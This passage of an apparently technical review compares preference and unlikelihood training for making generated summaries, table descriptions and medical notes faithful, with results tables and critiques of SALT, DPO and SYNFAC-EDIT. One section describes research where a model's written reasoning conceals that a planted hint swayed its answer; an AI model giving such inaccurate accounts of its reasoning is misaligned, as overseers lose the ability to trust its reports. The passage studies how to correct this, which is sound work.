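| E2E (restaurant details) | 92.62 | 94.64 | 41.81 | 38.70 |
| SAMSum (conversations) | 80.66 | 83.67 | 45.20 | 42.15 |
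| XSum (news) | 56.25 | 65.10 | 34.92 | 27.58 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 46.89 | 58.17 | 24.58 | 24.00 |

All seven faithfulness gains are statistically significant, and those on tables are between four and six points. Overlap with the references fell most on XSum, where the references often contain unsupported details, so writing less like them may be an improvement.

Five human annotators also compared descriptions of 125 ToTTo tables and preferred SCOPE's for faithfulness in 50 cases and the fine-tuned model's in 19, with the rest tied. SCOPE's lead was much narrower on FeTaQA, where GPT-4 rated its answers better 30.0% of the time and the fine-tuned model's better 24.5% of the time.

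The method doesn't seem to depend on DPO in particular. On ToTTo, Duong and colleagues got similar results with ORPO, which adds a preference term to ordinary likelihood training. They did not try unlikelihood training on the same negative examples.

### Preference training against unlikelihood

Two studies of medical notes compared DPO with a form of unlikelihood training. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) introduced SALT, a method for notes that a model drafts and a doctor or scribe then corrects. A program aligns the draft with the corrected version. Training penalises the words the person removed and raises the probability of those they kept or added. If the person changes "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin", training penalises "takes", "one" and "daily".

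This provides real errors without extra work, because people correct the notes anyway. SALT improved both a small and a large T5 model using a training set of only 1,279 corrected summaries from seven physicians. It also outperformed DPO on the same kind of data.

The method cannot handle every correction. In one example, the model wrote "chest pain" for a patient who had none, and the user changed this to "Denies chest pain". The user removed no words, so the method has none to penalise. As the loss is written, training on the draft makes the model more likely to begin with "chest", though training on the corrected note has the opposite effect.

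*SYNFAC-EDIT* (Mishra, Yao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human editors with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which either added errors to reference summaries of hospital records or corrected a smaller model's summaries. With Llama 2 7B, DPO raised the factuality score by 1.35% and SALT raised it by 2.04%. With GPT-2, the gains were 2.93% and 4.64%.

Mishra and colleagues explain that when two texts are nearly the same, DPO rewards and penalises many of the same words. This applies only to words after the first difference, since the reward and penalty on the words before it cancel out.

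The comparison favours unlikelihood, but not decisively. The test set had only 128 examples, which makes the gap for Llama 2 uncertain. SALT also includes likelihood training on the better summary, which plain DPO lacks, so the penalty may not have caused the difference. The edits were also unreliable. Three medical experts checked a sample of ten and judged that only 54% of GPT-4's instructions for adding errors introduced errors, and that 43% of its instructions for correcting errors improved factuality.

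### Unlikelihood in large reasoning models

Researchers still use the unlikelihood loss, now on much larger models. Hase and Potts (2026) use it in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* to make a model's written reasoning more faithful, meaning true to what influenced the model's answer rather than to a source.

One method has a model answer a multiple-choice question that includes a hint, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor. A second model uses the first model's reasoning to predict what the first would have answered without the hint. If the reasoning leads to a wrong prediction, it becomes a negative example, and the first model rewrites it to state that the hint influenced the answer. Training then applies a likelihood loss to the rewritten version and an unlikelihood loss to the original.

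For gpt-oss-120b on one dataset, the share of influenced answers that the second model detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The method also worked on Qwen3-235B. However, it is doubtful that the penalty contributed to these results. The printed loss is $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the entire reasoning text and answer. In one experiment, the reasoning averaged 137 words. Even if each word had a probability of 0.9, the whole text would have a probability below one in a million, so the penalty would have almost no gradient.

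That would explain why Hase and Potts saw little difference between penalty weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 1. If their code applies the loss to each token instead, this objection no longer applies. Their comparison with training on positive examples alone is inconclusive because it also changed how much weight each example had.

### What carries over to encoder-decoder models

All these losses depend only on the probabilities of output tokens, so they apply unchanged to an encoder-decoder model. Experiments with targeted negative training and SALT show that penalising real errors can work with T5. The gains that Huang, Yan and colleagues and Duong and colleagues report are less certain to carry over, because they come from larger decoder-only models that make different mistakes.

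For table descriptions, the main obstacle is collecting enough errors. Human raters found about 39% of the fine-tuned T5's answers on FeTaQA unfaithful. At that rate, one answer to each of the 7,325 training questions would give about 2,800 negatives, compared with nearly 239,000 from swapping names. The model would probably make fewer mistakes on questions it had already trained on, so researchers would need to keep some questions out of training, as Duong and colleagues did. They could also collect more errors by sampling several answers per question.

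Unlikelihood training would still miss some of T5's errors. In the study by Priyanka and colleagues, the fine-tuned model tended to leave facts out as well as corrupt them, and when a fact is missing, there are no words to mark as wrong.
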